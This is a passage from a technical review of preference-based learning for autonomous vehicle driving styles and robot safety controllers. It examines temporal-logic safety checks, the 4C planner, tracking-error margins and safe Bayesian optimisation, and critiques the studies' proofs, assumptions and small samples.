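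After that, the set of candidate behaviours never changes. The software can only choose pairs from it, and the learned weights can only change their ranking. Whatever the user answers, both trajectories in each question and the one finally ranked first come from this checked set. This holds throughout the learning, including the first few questions, when the estimate of the user's preferences is poor.

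The soundness proof shows that no positive weights can rank a rule-breaking trajectory above a rule-abiding one. As long as every trajectory in the set is safe, this guarantee adds no safety, because even a random ranking would be safe. Soundness becomes useful if a rule-breaking trajectory enters the set later, or if someone uses the learned formula to produce new driving behaviour.

What the check covers depends on the formulas. For the pedestrian scene, the traffic rule is

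$$\Box\,(d \geq 2)\;\wedge\;\Diamond\Box_{[0,1]}\,(v = 0)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the pedestrian and $v$ the car's speed. The car must always stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian, and at some point it must stand still for a short interval. Unlike the stop-sign formula in the pilot study, this one lets the car drive on afterwards. However, the formula doesn't contain the car's position relative to the sign. The researchers describe the rule as stopping before the stop sign, but a car that stops beyond it would pass the check too.

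The overtaking formula also has no term for the speed limit mentioned in the description of the scene. Its traffic rule requires a distance of at least 2 metres from the other vehicle, which a car travelling at 30 m/s covers in less than a tenth of a second. The racing drivers may well have stopped at the line and kept to the speed limit, but a check against these formulas would not have detected a violation of either rule.

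Both formulas also contain conditions that any reasonable driver meets, such as a limit on acceleration. These conditions do little for safety, but the researchers included them because each one adds weights, which lets the formula represent more varied preferences.

### The theorem bounds agreement

The study's main theorem bounds how well the learned weights match the user's answers, not the probability of safe driving.

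The theorem compares two weightings from the sample: the most probable one, which the software returns, and the one that reproduces the largest number of the user's answers. These can differ, because probability also depends on how confidently a weighting predicts each answer. Their agreement is the share of the questions asked so far on which both favour the same trajectory. Suppose that every weighting in the sample gives every possible answer a probability of either at most $u$ or at least $1-u$, with $u$ no greater than 0.5. Then

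$$\text{agreement} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\log(1-u)}{\log u}$$

The proof considers $L$ questions and the case least favourable to the best-fitting weighting:

1. The best-fitting weighting matches all $L$ answers, but as hesitantly as the assumption allows. It gives each answer a probability of $1-u$, so its total is $(1-u)^L$.
2. A rival contradicts $N$ of the answers. It can give each of these a probability of at most $u$. Even if it is practically certain of all the others, its total is at most $u^N$.
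3. All weightings start out equally probable, so the rival can win only if $u^N \geq (1-u)^L$. Taking logarithms gives $N \leq L\,\log(1-u)/\log u$, which is the bound.

For the study's values, $u = 0.36$ and 12 questions, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.437. The guaranteed agreement is therefore about 56%, and $N$ can be at most 5.2, which allows up to five disagreements. With five, the rival's total is 0.0060, higher than the 0.0047 for the weighting that matched every answer. With six, the rival's total drops to 0.0022, which is lower. The theorem therefore guarantees agreement on at least seven of the twelve questions, one more than two people answering by coin toss would average.

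The bound varies greatly with $u$:

| $u$ | Smallest score difference | Guaranteed agreement | Disagreements allowed in 12 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 95% | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.75 | 66% | 4 |
| 0.36 | 0.58 | 56% | 5 |
| 0.46 | 0.16 | 21% | 9 |

A small $u$ worked badly in simulation, despite its appeal in this table. It makes the software treat every answer as nearly certain and discard any weighting that contradicts even one. After 20 questions, many weightings still fit all the answers and had almost equal probabilities, and the one the software picked did poorly on questions it had not asked. Karagulle and colleagues found that values between 0.32 and 0.46 worked best, which is why the study's guarantee is so weak.

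The first step of the proof also assumes that some weighting in the sample matches every answer. The theorem does not list this assumption, and the bound can fail without it. In an invented example with $u = 0.36$, the best-fitting weighting matches eleven answers, giving each a probability of 64%, but gives the twelfth a probability of only 0.1%. The product of these probabilities is about 7 in a million. A second weighting contradicts those eleven answers, giving each a probability of 36%, but gives the twelfth a probability of 100%, so its product is about 13 in a million. The software would return the second weighting, which disagrees with the best-fitting one on all twelve questions.

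People do give inconsistent answers, so this case matters in practice. In about half of the cases in the human study, the returned weighting contradicted at least one answer. The results don't show whether another weighting in the sample matched every answer.

Even where the bound holds, it covers only the questions already asked and contains no distance, speed or traffic rule. If the learned weights contradict five of the user's twelve answers, the car may drive in a style the user dislikes, but that style still comes from the checked set.

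### Tests with simulated users

To find out how many questions the method needs, the researchers simulated users who answered according to a known weighting. In the first test, this weighting was in the software's sample, the answers had no errors, and the software kept asking questions until it reached 99% confidence, with no limit on the number. The table shows the results of 100 runs per scene.

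| | Pedestrian, chosen questions | Pedestrian, random questions | Overtaking, chosen questions | Overtaking, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of questions | 10 | 25.5 | 10 | 24 |
| Mean number of questions | 18.1 | 37.0 | 10.4 | 26.1 |
| Runs that found the correct weighting | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing which questions to ask cut the number needed by more than half without reducing accuracy. In the pedestrian scene, a few very long runs pulled the mean well above the median. This speed is possible only because the sample of weightings is finite, since ten two-option answers can distinguish at most 1,024 weightings.

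A random sample of weightings will almost never include a real user's weighting. When the researchers left the correct weighting out of the sample, the best substitute still agreed with it on 88% of all possible questions in the pedestrian scene and 83% in the overtaking scene.

The simulated users also gave noisy answers in tests limited to 12 questions. The software found the correct weighting in 96% and 97% of the runs. But the users made most of their mistakes on questions where their own weighting scored the two trajectories almost equally, as the model assumes. A real person may get an easy question wrong by misremembering the first trajectory or pressing the wrong button. The model can assign such a mistake a tiny probability, so a single one can nearly rule out the correct weighting.

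### The study with eleven people

Eleven people, with an average age of about 30, sat in the driver's seat of a simulator with a 250-degree projection. Each question showed them two recorded trajectories, which they could replay as often as they liked. They answered up to 12 questions per scene. In three further validation questions, they compared the trajectory that the learned weights ranked first with the one ranked last, the one ranked in the middle and a random one. Each scene took less than 20 minutes. The researchers discarded one person's overtaking data, which left 21 cases.

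On average, the learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used for learning and 79% of the validation answers (50 of 63). Validation agreement was 86% (44 of 51) in the 17 cases where the software had reached 99% confidence, but only 6 of 12 in the other four cases, which is no better than guessing. The confidence level is therefore a useful warning sign but not a reliable one, since in one of the confident cases the weights disagreed with at least two of the three validation answers.

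Every validation question included the top-ranked trajectory, so the test mostly measured whether people liked the software's first choice. That is the right measure for a car that will drive only one way, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the ranking. The study also had no group that answered random questions, so the evidence that choosing questions saves effort over asking random ones comes from simulated users.

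The simulator stands on a platform that can move in six directions. The platform was on when the racing drivers recorded the trajectories, but the researchers left it off for the participants, who could see a car brake hard but not feel it. This is a serious limitation for the pedestrian scene, because the formula includes acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which passengers notice mainly through their bodies. Someone who likes a brisk stop on a screen may not like it in a moving car.

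The question logs of six participants show how the software chose its questions. It asked three of them to compare trajectories 2 and 10 in the pedestrian scene, which differ clearly in how the distance to the pedestrian changes, and always did so in the first half of the session. It never asked anyone to compare trajectories 0 and 2, which look much alike. Yet the learned weights ranked trajectory 0 second and trajectory 2 eleventh for one participant, and trajectory 0 thirteenth and trajectory 2 fifth for another.

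Karagulle and colleagues take this as a sign that the logical formula captures differences that a simple comparison of the curves misses. They may be right, but nobody compared the two trajectories directly, so the large gaps in rank may also be a by-product of the weights that happened to fit the other answers.

### A highly ranked trajectory that slight noise makes unsafe

For Participant 11, the learned weights ranked trajectory 14 fourth out of 17 in the pedestrian scene. When the researchers added a small amount of random noise to the trajectory, it broke the rules, its score turned negative, and it dropped to last place. They present this as a strength of the method, because the ranking reflects a violation that would be hard to see in the curves.

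The original trajectory in the example is also a concern, because the check before the questionnaire tests only whether a recording satisfies the formula and sets no minimum margin. The learned weights can rank a trajectory near the top even if it barely passes. A real car never reproduces a recording exactly, so small tracking errors could have the same effect as the noise.

How worrying this is depends on which signal the researchers disturbed, which they don't specify. If they disturbed the distance to the pedestrian, trajectory 14 came very close to the 2-metre limit, and a car that follows it slightly inaccurately would get too close. If they disturbed the speed, the result doesn't show a problem specific to trajectory 14, because the formula requires a speed of exactly zero and almost any noise in the speed would make all 17 trajectories fail.

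A designer could accept only trajectories that keep, say, 3 metres from the pedestrian and have some tolerance around zero speed. This would leave fewer styles to choose from but make the check more meaningful for a moving car.

### When learning creates new candidates

Seventeen recordings per scene are enough for a study, but a car encounters far more situations than anyone can record in advance. As future work, Karagulle and colleagues suggest generating trajectories automatically during learning, which would require software that can design rule-abiding driving behaviour almost in real time. Automatic generation would also remove the precaution that safety during learning now depends on, so a person or program would have to check each new trajectory before the user experiences it.

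Several systems already create behaviours while they learn. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, adjust five weights in a trajectory planner. For every question, the software picks two new settings of these weights, and a simulated car drives a 2.4-kilometre handling track with each. The planner's constraints on road edges and tyre grip apply whatever the weights are. Within those limits, the standard method still tried out excessive speeds, needlessly slow cornering, and hard braking or acceleration in bends, all of which a passenger in a real car would have experienced.

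To address this, they start the learning with comparisons derived from 22 laps by human drivers. In one run, the improved method's first question led to a setting that the standard method needed about 60 questions to match. The improved method also mostly avoided the extreme styles, but the human data only make such styles less likely to come up and don't rule them out.

On real hardware, trying a bad setting can cause damage. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) tuned robots, including a quadcopter that does backflips. The user compares two attempts and can also mark an attempt as a crash. The software then adds artificial comparisons in which every successful attempt beats the crashed one, so that it tends to avoid similar settings. On mathematical test functions, this reduced crashes by 63%. Menn and colleagues state that the method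 does not guarantee safety, and it can't, because the software learns by crashing which settings are dangerous. They also assume that the machine can recover from every crash, which nobody can assume for a car on the road.

The same paper distinguishes two other approaches by when their limits apply. Safe Bayesian optimisation respects the limits at every trial with high probability, but it needs assumptions about how smoothly the outcome changes with the settings. Constrained Bayesian optimisation requires only the final setting to respect the limits and may break them during the search, so only the safe method is acceptable with a passenger on board.

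Corrections by the driver can also produce behaviour that nobody has checked. In the Porsche study, the software rewrote the speed profile after every drive. For pedal corrections, Schwager and colleagues first move the start of the correction forward, because people react late. They then average the old profile with the driver's speed and smooth the result. The original function never exceeds the speed limit, but the averaging formula has no such cap. If the profile and the speed limit are both 50 km/h and the driver accelerates to 60, the new profile is about 55. If the driver accelerates to 60 again on the next drive, the profile rises to 57.5.

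The Cornell system relies on a supervisor during each ride because its learning rides are new every time. According to Mo and colleagues, the supervisor stepped in on 1.6% of the control steps in these rides, or roughly 9,000 times. After learning, the rate depended on the passenger and was highest, at 4.3%, for a simulated passenger who cared only about speed and was highly susceptible to motion sickness. When a system chooses from a set of checked trajectories, a preference for speed changes only which one ranks first, but here it can also change how often the car needs the supervisor as its last safeguard.

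### When preferences change

The algorithm assumes that each user has one fixed weighting. It multiplies the probabilities from all the answers, so the first answer counts as much as the latest. It never repeats a question, although repetition would be the simplest way to detect a change in the user's preferences, and it permanently stops asking questions once its confidence is high enough.

Suppose the software assigns 99% probability to one weighting and 1% to another, and the user's taste then shifts to the second. If the questions continued, and each new answer had a probability of 64% under the second weighting and 36% under the first, it would take eight answers, or two-thirds of the questionnaire, for the two weightings to become equally likely.

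Mo and colleagues also assume fixed preferences, but they say the assumption could be dropped by modeling how preferences change over time or by discounting older comparisons. If a discount had reduced the odds in the example from 99:1 to about 10:1, four answers would be enough. But discounting also makes the estimate noisier for users whose preferences haven't changed, because it gradually reduces the weight of good evidence too.

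*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) adds that a software update can change what the car does well. A stored profile that worked on familiar trips may then mislead both the car and its driver. The paper proposes long-term tests that compare permanent memory, memory of recent history only, and no memory. Karagulle and colleagues' sessions lasted less than 20 minutes per scene, too short to reveal these effects.

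When the car chooses from a fixed set of checked trajectories, an outdated estimate of the user's preferences makes the ride less pleasant but doesn't break any rule in the formula. A system that generates its own candidate trajectories exposes the user to untried behaviour each time it detects a change in preferences and starts exploring again, so its safety check has to work for as long as the car keeps learning.

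## From learned preferences to a driven trajectory

The studies described so far end by ranking existing trajectories. In 2024, Karagulle's group at Michigan presented 4C, which uses the learned formula to compute a new trajectory. 4C stands for "custom-and-correct-by-construction controller". It is called correct by construction because the rules are part of the calculation from the start. The guarantee covers a plan made with a simplified model of the car. In a small pilot, a more realistic simulated car could not fully follow such plans, and three of the four participants preferred their own driving.

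### How 4C computes a trajectory

4C uses two kinds of input from the user. The online procedure chooses pairwise comparisons, and the user's answers determine the weights in the weighted robustness, which is the score computed from the traffic rules. Recordings of the user's driving provide habits that the rules leave out, such as where in the lane a car normally drives.

In the test scenario, a car approaches an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the street. The car must stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian, reach a goal region, and keep its acceleration to at most 10 m/s² and its jerk to at most 30 m/s³. Ordinary driving never comes near the last two limits. Among all the trajectories that the vehicle model can produce, the software looks for the one that minimises

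$$J(x,\bar{x}) - \lambda\, r(s,\phi_w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(s,\phi) > 0$$

Here $J$ measures how far the plan $x$ departs from the demonstration $\bar{x}$, and $r(s,\phi_w)$ is the plan's score under the user's weights, where $s$ denotes the quantities in the rules. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. If the user has recorded several demonstrations, the software uses the one with the highest score.

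PyTeLo, a tool introduced in *A Flexible and Efficient Temporal Logic Tool for Python* (2023), translates the formula into a mixed-integer linear program. The weights are now known, so the products of unknown weights that complicated learning no longer occur. The problem is still large because a 12-second plan has 120 time steps, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables (Sadraddini and Belta, *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*, 2015).

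### The proposition and its assumptions

4C's central proposition is that if the model can strictly satisfy the rules, meaning it can produce at least one trajectory with positive robustness, then the trajectory with the highest score satisfies them. Positive weights don't change the sign of the robustness, so a trajectory with positive robustness also has a positive score. The best trajectory scores at least as high, so its score is positive too, and it obeys every rule.

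This argument applies when the search maximizes the score alone. If the objective also includes closeness to the user's demonstration, a plan that breaks a rule could rank highest because it resembles what the user did. The constraint $r(s,\phi) > 0$ excludes every plan that breaks a rule, so a user can demonstrate unsafe driving and still get a plan that obeys the rules.

Requiring robustness strictly above zero excludes some rules. No plan could meet the constraint if the rule were to come to a full stop, because that rule's robustness is never above zero. That may be why 4C's formula omits the full stop that the online study required in its pedestrian scene.

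The proposition also depends on how the software represents the car and its surroundings:

- **The vehicle model is linear.** The group starts from the bicycle model, which merges the two wheels on each axle into one, and approximates it around the demonstration's initial state. Their example uses a speed of 0.5 m/s. For driving straight ahead this works well, but the effect of steering depends on speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s and pointing 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the side moves sideways at 1 m/s, whereas the example model predicts 0.05 m/s.
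- **Time advances in steps of 0.1 seconds.** Sadraddini and Belta note that a rule can hold at every sampled moment and fail in between. If a car passes a pedestrian at 10 m/s and is exactly 2 metres away at two successive samples, it comes about 6 centimetres closer between them.
- **The software knows the pedestrian's path in advance.** A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s and hesitates for half a second ends up 0.7 metres from the predicted position.
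- **The software plans only once.** The plan covers the full length of the demonstration, and 4C doesn't recompute it if something unexpected happens.

The printed equations define distance as the distance from the pedestrian to the car's centre of mass. The example model implies that the front axle is about 1.5 metres ahead of that point, and on an ordinary car the bumper is most of a metre further forward. Unless the code corrects for this, a plan could satisfy the 2-metre rule even if the car touches the pedestrian.

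### Plans for simulated users

The group first tested 4C with three sets of weights. In the first, all weights were 1. The second came from a simulated user who always picked the trajectory with the higher score under a hidden set of weights, and the third came from one who always picked the lower-scoring trajectory.

With $\lambda = 0$, the weights had no effect, and the plans stayed close to the demonstration. Raising $\lambda$ to 100 and 1,000 moved the plans further from it. With the third set of weights, the car crossed before the pedestrian arrived, although the demonstration had ended short of the pedestrian.

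That plan satisfies the formula, which requires a distance but doesn't specify who goes first. The group attributes the variety of plans to this flexibility. However, the difference between yielding and crossing first matters to a passenger, and in many places the law requires the car to yield. Crossing first also relies heavily on the prediction, since a pedestrian who walks faster than expected reaches the car's path sooner. A designer who wants the car to yield has to write that into the formula, because the weights can't add a missing rule.

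When the group left out the demonstration and maximised only the score, the cars slowed down or steered towards the edge of the lane to get as far from the pedestrian as possible, which few drivers do.

In another test, the demonstration broke the 2-metre rule 12 seconds into the drive. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the plans for all three sets of weights still obeyed it, which confirms that the constraint works as intended within the model.

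### The four-person pilot

The pilot study had only four participants. Each recorded several demonstrations on a simulator with a monitor, a steering wheel and pedals, and discarded the ones they disliked. They then watched pairs of videos, imagined themselves as passengers and chose the drive they preferred. Each participant compared up to 20 pairs, or fewer if the software reached 99% confidence sooner. 4C used these choices and the best demonstration to compute two trajectories for each person, one with $\lambda = 100$ and one with $\lambda = 1$.

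The simulated car in CARLA has more complicated physics than the linear model, so a separate low-level controller steered it along each plan and corrected deviations. The participants compared the replays without knowing which ones 4C had generated.

Three of the four preferred the version with $\lambda = 100$ to the one with $\lambda = 1$, which they found unnatural. This is puzzling, because a smaller $\lambda$ should keep the plan closer to the demonstration. The result would make more sense if the $\lambda = 1$ version had ignored the demonstration, as in one of the synthetic tests.

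Three of the four also preferred their own demonstration to the version with $\lambda = 100$, because the demonstration seemed smoother. The group names model mismatch and the low-level controller as a likely cause. The simulated CARLA car could not fully follow a plan made for a simpler car model, and its motion became jerkier. The demonstrations came from the CARLA car, so it could reproduce them smoothly.

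Four people are far too few to establish either preference. If all four had chosen by coin toss, there would still be a 31% chance that at least three would favour the demonstration. At 95% confidence, three out of four is compatible with anything from 19% to 99% of users preferring their own driving. The group deliberately kept the sample small to collect ideas for later studies, and warns against broad conclusions.

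The mismatch also affects safety, which the pilot did not evaluate. The published results include the participants' choices but not how far the replayed cars stayed from the pedestrian, so it is unknown whether the actual outcomes obeyed the 2-metre rule.

### How large the margin has to be

Tracking error is the distance between the car's planned and actual positions. Suppose a rule requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and the car follows its plan with an error of up to 0.3 metres. If the plan keeps 2.1 metres away, it satisfies the rule, but the car can still come as close as 1.8 metres and break it. The plan must therefore keep at least 2.3 metres away. In general, the plan must add a margin to the required distance that is at least as large as the worst tracking error.

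4C accepts any positive robustness, however small, and optimisation tends to push plans to the limit of what the rules allow. Sadraddini and Belta simulated a system that had to keep moving back and forth between two zones with as little control effort as possible. The best plan only touched the edge of each zone, so its robustness was zero. When they added disturbances of up to 0.2 that the planner did not account for, the system sometimes missed a zone. 4C can produce a plan with similarly little margin if the user's demonstration breaks a rule and $\lambda$ is small, because the closest permitted plan may lie right at the limit.

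One fix is to require an unweighted robustness of at least 0.3 instead of just a positive one. If the threshold applied to the weighted robustness, the required distance would depend on the user's weights. For a user whose weight on the distance rule is 3, a plan that keeps 2.1 metres away would pass, because 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, while a weight of 0.1 would require the car to stay 5 metres away. Since each time step has its own weight, the required distance could also change from one moment to the next.

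Unweighted robustness still mixes units, because it takes the minimum over values in metres, m/s² and m/s³. Tightening each rule in its own unit is clearer, by replacing "at least 2 metres" with "at least 2.3 metres" and shrinking the goal region by 0.3 metres. The planner can then use the learned weights to choose among all the plans that satisfy the tightened rules.

The margin also has to cover the other differences between the model and reality. With 0.3 metres added for tracking error, 0.06 metres for the time between samples and 0.7 metres for a pedestrian who hesitates, the plan would need to keep about 3.1 metres away.

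### Planners with built-in margins

The 4C group cites earlier research on this problem, including *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots* by Fainekos, Girard and colleagues. Their method plans for a simple robot that can change velocity instantly, then uses a controller to make a more realistic robot, with limited acceleration, follow the plan. The planner enlarges every area to avoid and shrinks every area to visit by the largest tracking error. Fainekos and colleagues prove that if the simple robot satisfies the adjusted rules, the realistic one satisfies the original rules.

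The error bound in metres is twice the robot's top speed in metres per second. For a robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, the margin is 1 metre. At 10 m/s it would be 20 metres, which is too large to be useful at a crosswalk, so a car needs a tighter bound.

Tube-based predictive control, a standard technique in control engineering, is one way to get a safety guarantee. Predictive control computes a plan, applies its first command, and then plans again from the new position. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) describes the tube-based version as splitting the motion into a nominal plan without disturbances and an error around it. A feedback controller keeps the error within a region called the tube, and the planner tightens the constraints on the nominal plan to leave room for that error. Some designs use a tube that widens along the plan,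 while others use the widest tube throughout.

*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) gives an example for a two-wheeled balancing machine, in which the tube's width at each step is 0.815 times its previous width plus the error that one disturbance can add. The width therefore levels off at about 5.4 times the one-step error (1/(1 − 0.815)). For a car with a one-step error of 5 centimetres, this would be a margin of 27 centimetres. Without the 0.815 factor, the same errors could add up to 6 metres over 120 steps.

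Sadraddini and Belta combine repeated planning with temporal logic. For each future step, their planner subtracts from each rule's margin the most that disturbances could reduce it, and requires the rules to still hold. With disturbances of up to 0.2, the system that had missed its zones now reached them every time. The proof assumes a known linear model and a hard limit on disturbances.

For errors with no hard limit, *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes a tube that contains the whole motion with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. It then tightens every rule in the formula by the width of this tube. If the plan satisfies the tightened formula, the real motion satisfies the original one with at least the chosen probability. The bound covers continuous time, so it needs no extra allowance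 for motion between samples.

The tests used simulated vehicles that had to reach goal areas while avoiding obstacles. The table shows how often the vehicles satisfied the original formula. Each vehicle had 10,000 runs with a margin.

| Method | Point mass | Car | Aircraft | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, no margin | 0.2% | 2.6% | 34.6% | 50.0% |
| Replanning, no margin | 21.8% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 77.6% |
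| Feedback with margin | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row resembles the 4C pilot, where a controller followed a fixed plan without a margin. The percentages don't carry over to 4C, because these tasks had narrow passages and the planner minimised control effort, while 4C can reward a larger distance. But the table shows that the margin made the difference in these tasks, and that a good tracking controller, or even constant replanning, may not be enough without one.

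Ma and colleagues also tested the method on a four-legged robot, which completed all 50 runs on each of two tasks. They planned with a model much simpler than the robot's real dynamics and estimated the mismatch by comparing the model's predictions with the simulated robot's movements. A developer could do the same for 4C by measuring how far the CARLA car strays from its plans. But the probability in the guarantee is only as reliable as this estimate. Unlike a car at a crosswalk, the robot also had a motion-capture system to locate it and obstacles that stood still.

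### The cost in feasibility and comfort

A margin reduces the number of plans available. If a road leaves room to pass a pedestrian with 2.2 metres to spare, a car with a 2-metre rule can drive past, but one that adds a 0.3-metre margin has to wait. If the tube is wider than the goal area, no plan exists. When Sadraddini and Belta raised the limit on disturbances from 0.2 to 0.5, their planner found no robust solution. It then relaxed the rules by the smallest possible amount, which keeps the system moving but without a guarantee.

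In the bound from Ma and colleagues, raising the probability from 99.9% to 99.99% widens the tube by at most about 15%. Larger disturbances have a greater effect, because the width grows in proportion to them.

The controller also needs some braking and steering in reserve to correct errors. *Dynamic Tube MPC for Nonlinear Systems* (2019) therefore tightens the limits on both the actuators and the vehicle's state. If a car can brake at 8 m/s² and corrections may take up to 1.5 m/s², the plan can use only 6.5 m/s². At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car then has to start braking 17.3 metres before its planned stopping point instead of 14.1.

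A controller that corrects strongly keeps the tube narrow but can make the ride jerky, which the pilot's participants seem to have disliked. A gentler controller gives a smoother ride but needs a wider margin, so the car will wait more often.

Personalisation makes the margin harder to choose because each user gets a different trajectory. A person who likes brisk driving may get a plan with higher speeds and sharper turns, which the car follows less accurately. A margin measured on calm drives could then be too small for the users who come closest to the limits. Ma and colleagues describe two ways to handle a margin that depends on the plan. The software can alternate between planning and recomputing the tube until the margin is large enough for the plan, or it can use one wider margin that holds for every plan. The wider margin restricts even a cautious user's plan to allow for errors that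 only faster driving would cause.

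## Tuning a safety controller from user feedback

Margins for tracking error, sensor error and delay add up, so if an engineer sets each for the worst case, the machine may be safe only because it barely moves. *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) instead lets a user find a compromise by trial and error. The machine runs with one setting of its safety controller, the user judges the result, and software picks the next setting. Unlike the racing drivers' recordings, which the researchers checked beforehand, these settings are unchecked, so the machine has to carry out each one before the user can say whether it was safe.

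The controller ran on a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, which had to walk between obstacles to a goal at no more than 0.3 m/s. The method carries over to cars because it only adjusts a few numbers in a control barrier function's condition, and a car can use the same kind of condition to keep its distance. Cosner and colleagues name autonomous vehicles as a future application. A mistake would be more serious in a car, though, because a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) moves at 50 times the robot's speed limit and has 2,500 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram.

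### Four numbers that control caution

The safety function $h$ is the distance between the robot and an obstacle, less their radii and less a further amount when the robot faces the obstacle. The safety filter holds the robot's commands to this condition:

$$\dot h \;\geq\; -\alpha h + \varphi\, g^2 + a + b\,\|v\|$$

Here $v$ is the command (a forward speed and a turning rate), and $g$ measures how strongly a command can change $h$. The number $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\kappa$ in the car-following example. The other three parameters add caution. The term with $\varphi$ allows for legs that don't move exactly as commanded, and $a$ and $b$ allow for errors in the obstacle positions estimated from the cameras.

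The theorem behind the filter allows $h$ to fall slightly below zero. If $a$ and $b$ are large enough for the camera error, $h$ never drops below $-\delta^2/(4\alpha\varphi)$, where $\delta$ is the largest difference between the commanded and actual motion. Cosner and colleagues estimated the required values from the proof and got $b = 0.485$. With that setting, the simulated robot stayed safe but made no progress towards the goal.

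They therefore let the user search among much smaller values of $b$, from 0 to 0.05. Together with the steps for the other three numbers, this gives 13,310 possible settings, none of which meets the theorem's condition on $b$. Some may be safe anyway, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a large $a$ can make up for a small $b$ when the robot's speed is limited. Cosner and colleagues argue that any positive values give some robustness, so an unsafe setting need not be catastrophic. But about a quarter of the settings have a zero for $\varphi$, $a$ or $b$, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

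### How the software picks the next setting

1. The robot tries three settings drawn at random.
2. The user compares them and labels each one "safe" or "unsafe".
3. The software estimates a utility for the settings, along with its uncertainty. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings have similar utilities. A setting counts as safe if its utility is at least a threshold $\beta$.
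4. It draws a random line through the best setting so far and considers only the settings near this line and those already tried. This keeps the calculation manageable.
5. It drops every setting that fails a safety rule, draws three plausible utility functions from the model, and runs the setting that scores highest under each.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5.

The safety rule in step 5 comes from Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, who used it to learn which gaits people like in a walking exoskeleton. It admits a setting if

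$$\text{mean} + \lambda \times \text{uncertainty} > \beta$$

where the mean is the estimated utility and the uncertainty is its standard deviation. A positive $\lambda$ is optimistic and lets the software try settings that it knows little about. A negative $\lambda$ is more cautious. Cosner and colleagues set $\lambda = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0$. Because the model gives an unfamiliar setting a mean of zero, it fails the rule until good results from similar settings raise its estimate. The three random settings at the start get no such check.

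### Simulation, laboratory and grass

In simulation, the robot tried three settings in each of 30 rounds, with the measured obstacle positions off by 10 centimetres. Learning then continued on the real robot for seven rounds in a laboratory and three on grass, stopping in each place once the user was satisfied. The table shows the setting the user preferred after each stage, next to the setting from the proof.

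| Setting | $\alpha$ | $\varphi$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the proof | 2 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.485 |
| After simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| After the laboratory | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| After the grass | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

With the preferred settings, the robot passed between the obstacles. Cosner and colleagues report "only minor safety violations" during the simulated search. They also tried the final setting on other obstacle layouts, but they had no comparison group on hardware, and they mention only one user.

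The last row is a little worrying because, on grass, the user ended up with a much smaller $\varphi$, the number that allows for inaccurate walking. By the theorem's formula, the permitted shortfall for the same walking error is 4.8 times as large as with the laboratory setting. Grass probably makes a legged robot's walking less accurate, which under the formula would be a reason to increase $\varphi$. The user could see that the robot got through, but a single successful walk doesn't show how much error it could have tolerated.

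### Safe Bayesian optimisation

This kind of search, which uses a statistical model of earlier experiments to choose the next one, is called Bayesian optimisation. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, its best-known safe version. SafeOpt starts from a setting known to be safe and works outwards. For every setting in its safe set, it computes a pessimistic score, the mean minus a multiple of the uncertainty. It then subtracts the most that the score could fall between that setting and a neighbouring one. If the result is at or above the threshold, the neighbour joins the safe set. A common variant instead adds a setting if its own pessimistic score reaches the threshold.

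For a setting with an estimated utility of 0.8, an uncertainty of 1 and a threshold of 0, the robot's rule gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the robot may try it. The SafeOpt variant with a multiple of 2 gives 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and rejects the setting, which has a 21% chance of being unsafe under the model. If trials of similar settings cut the uncertainty to 0.3, the SafeOpt value rises to 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the setting is admitted. With an optimistic $\lambda$ of +0.5, the robot's rule would even admit a setting with an estimate of −0.4 and an uncertainty of 1, which has a 66% chance of being unsafe.

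Cosner and colleagues call their method "safety-aware" because it generally avoids unsafe settings but does not guarantee this. They decided against a guarantee because an algorithm that must never try an unsafe setting has to use worst-case assumptions about everything uncertain, and may then rule out settings that are both safe and good. In a test on artificial utility functions, averaged over 50 runs, their rule reduced the number of unsafe trials and had little effect on how well the software found the best setting. Li and colleagues got a similar result in simulation. With $\lambda = -0.45$, the software predicted preferences among acceptable gaits about as accurately as it did with no restriction.

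SafeOpt's guarantee is that, with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, every setting it tries is safe. The risk tolerance $\varepsilon$ covers the whole search, so the risk doesn't accumulate from trial to trial. The theorem also states that SafeOpt eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can reach safely. If a better driving style lies beyond a band of unsafe settings, SafeOpt will never find it. The proof needs four assumptions:

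- The search starts from at least one setting that is known to be safe.
- Measurement errors are bounded and average out to zero.
- The safety score changes by no more than a known amount per unit of change in the setting. Mathematicians call this amount a Lipschitz constant.
- The user of the algorithm knows an upper bound on how irregular the safety function is. The measure of irregularity is a norm, a number that is small for gently varying functions and large for functions with many sharp wiggles.

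### The bound that nobody knows

The last assumption matters because the bound on the norm, $B$, determines the multiple of the uncertainty that SafeOpt has to subtract. In the original paper, the multiple for trial number $t$ is

$$\sqrt{2B + 300\,\gamma\,\ln^3(t/\varepsilon)}$$

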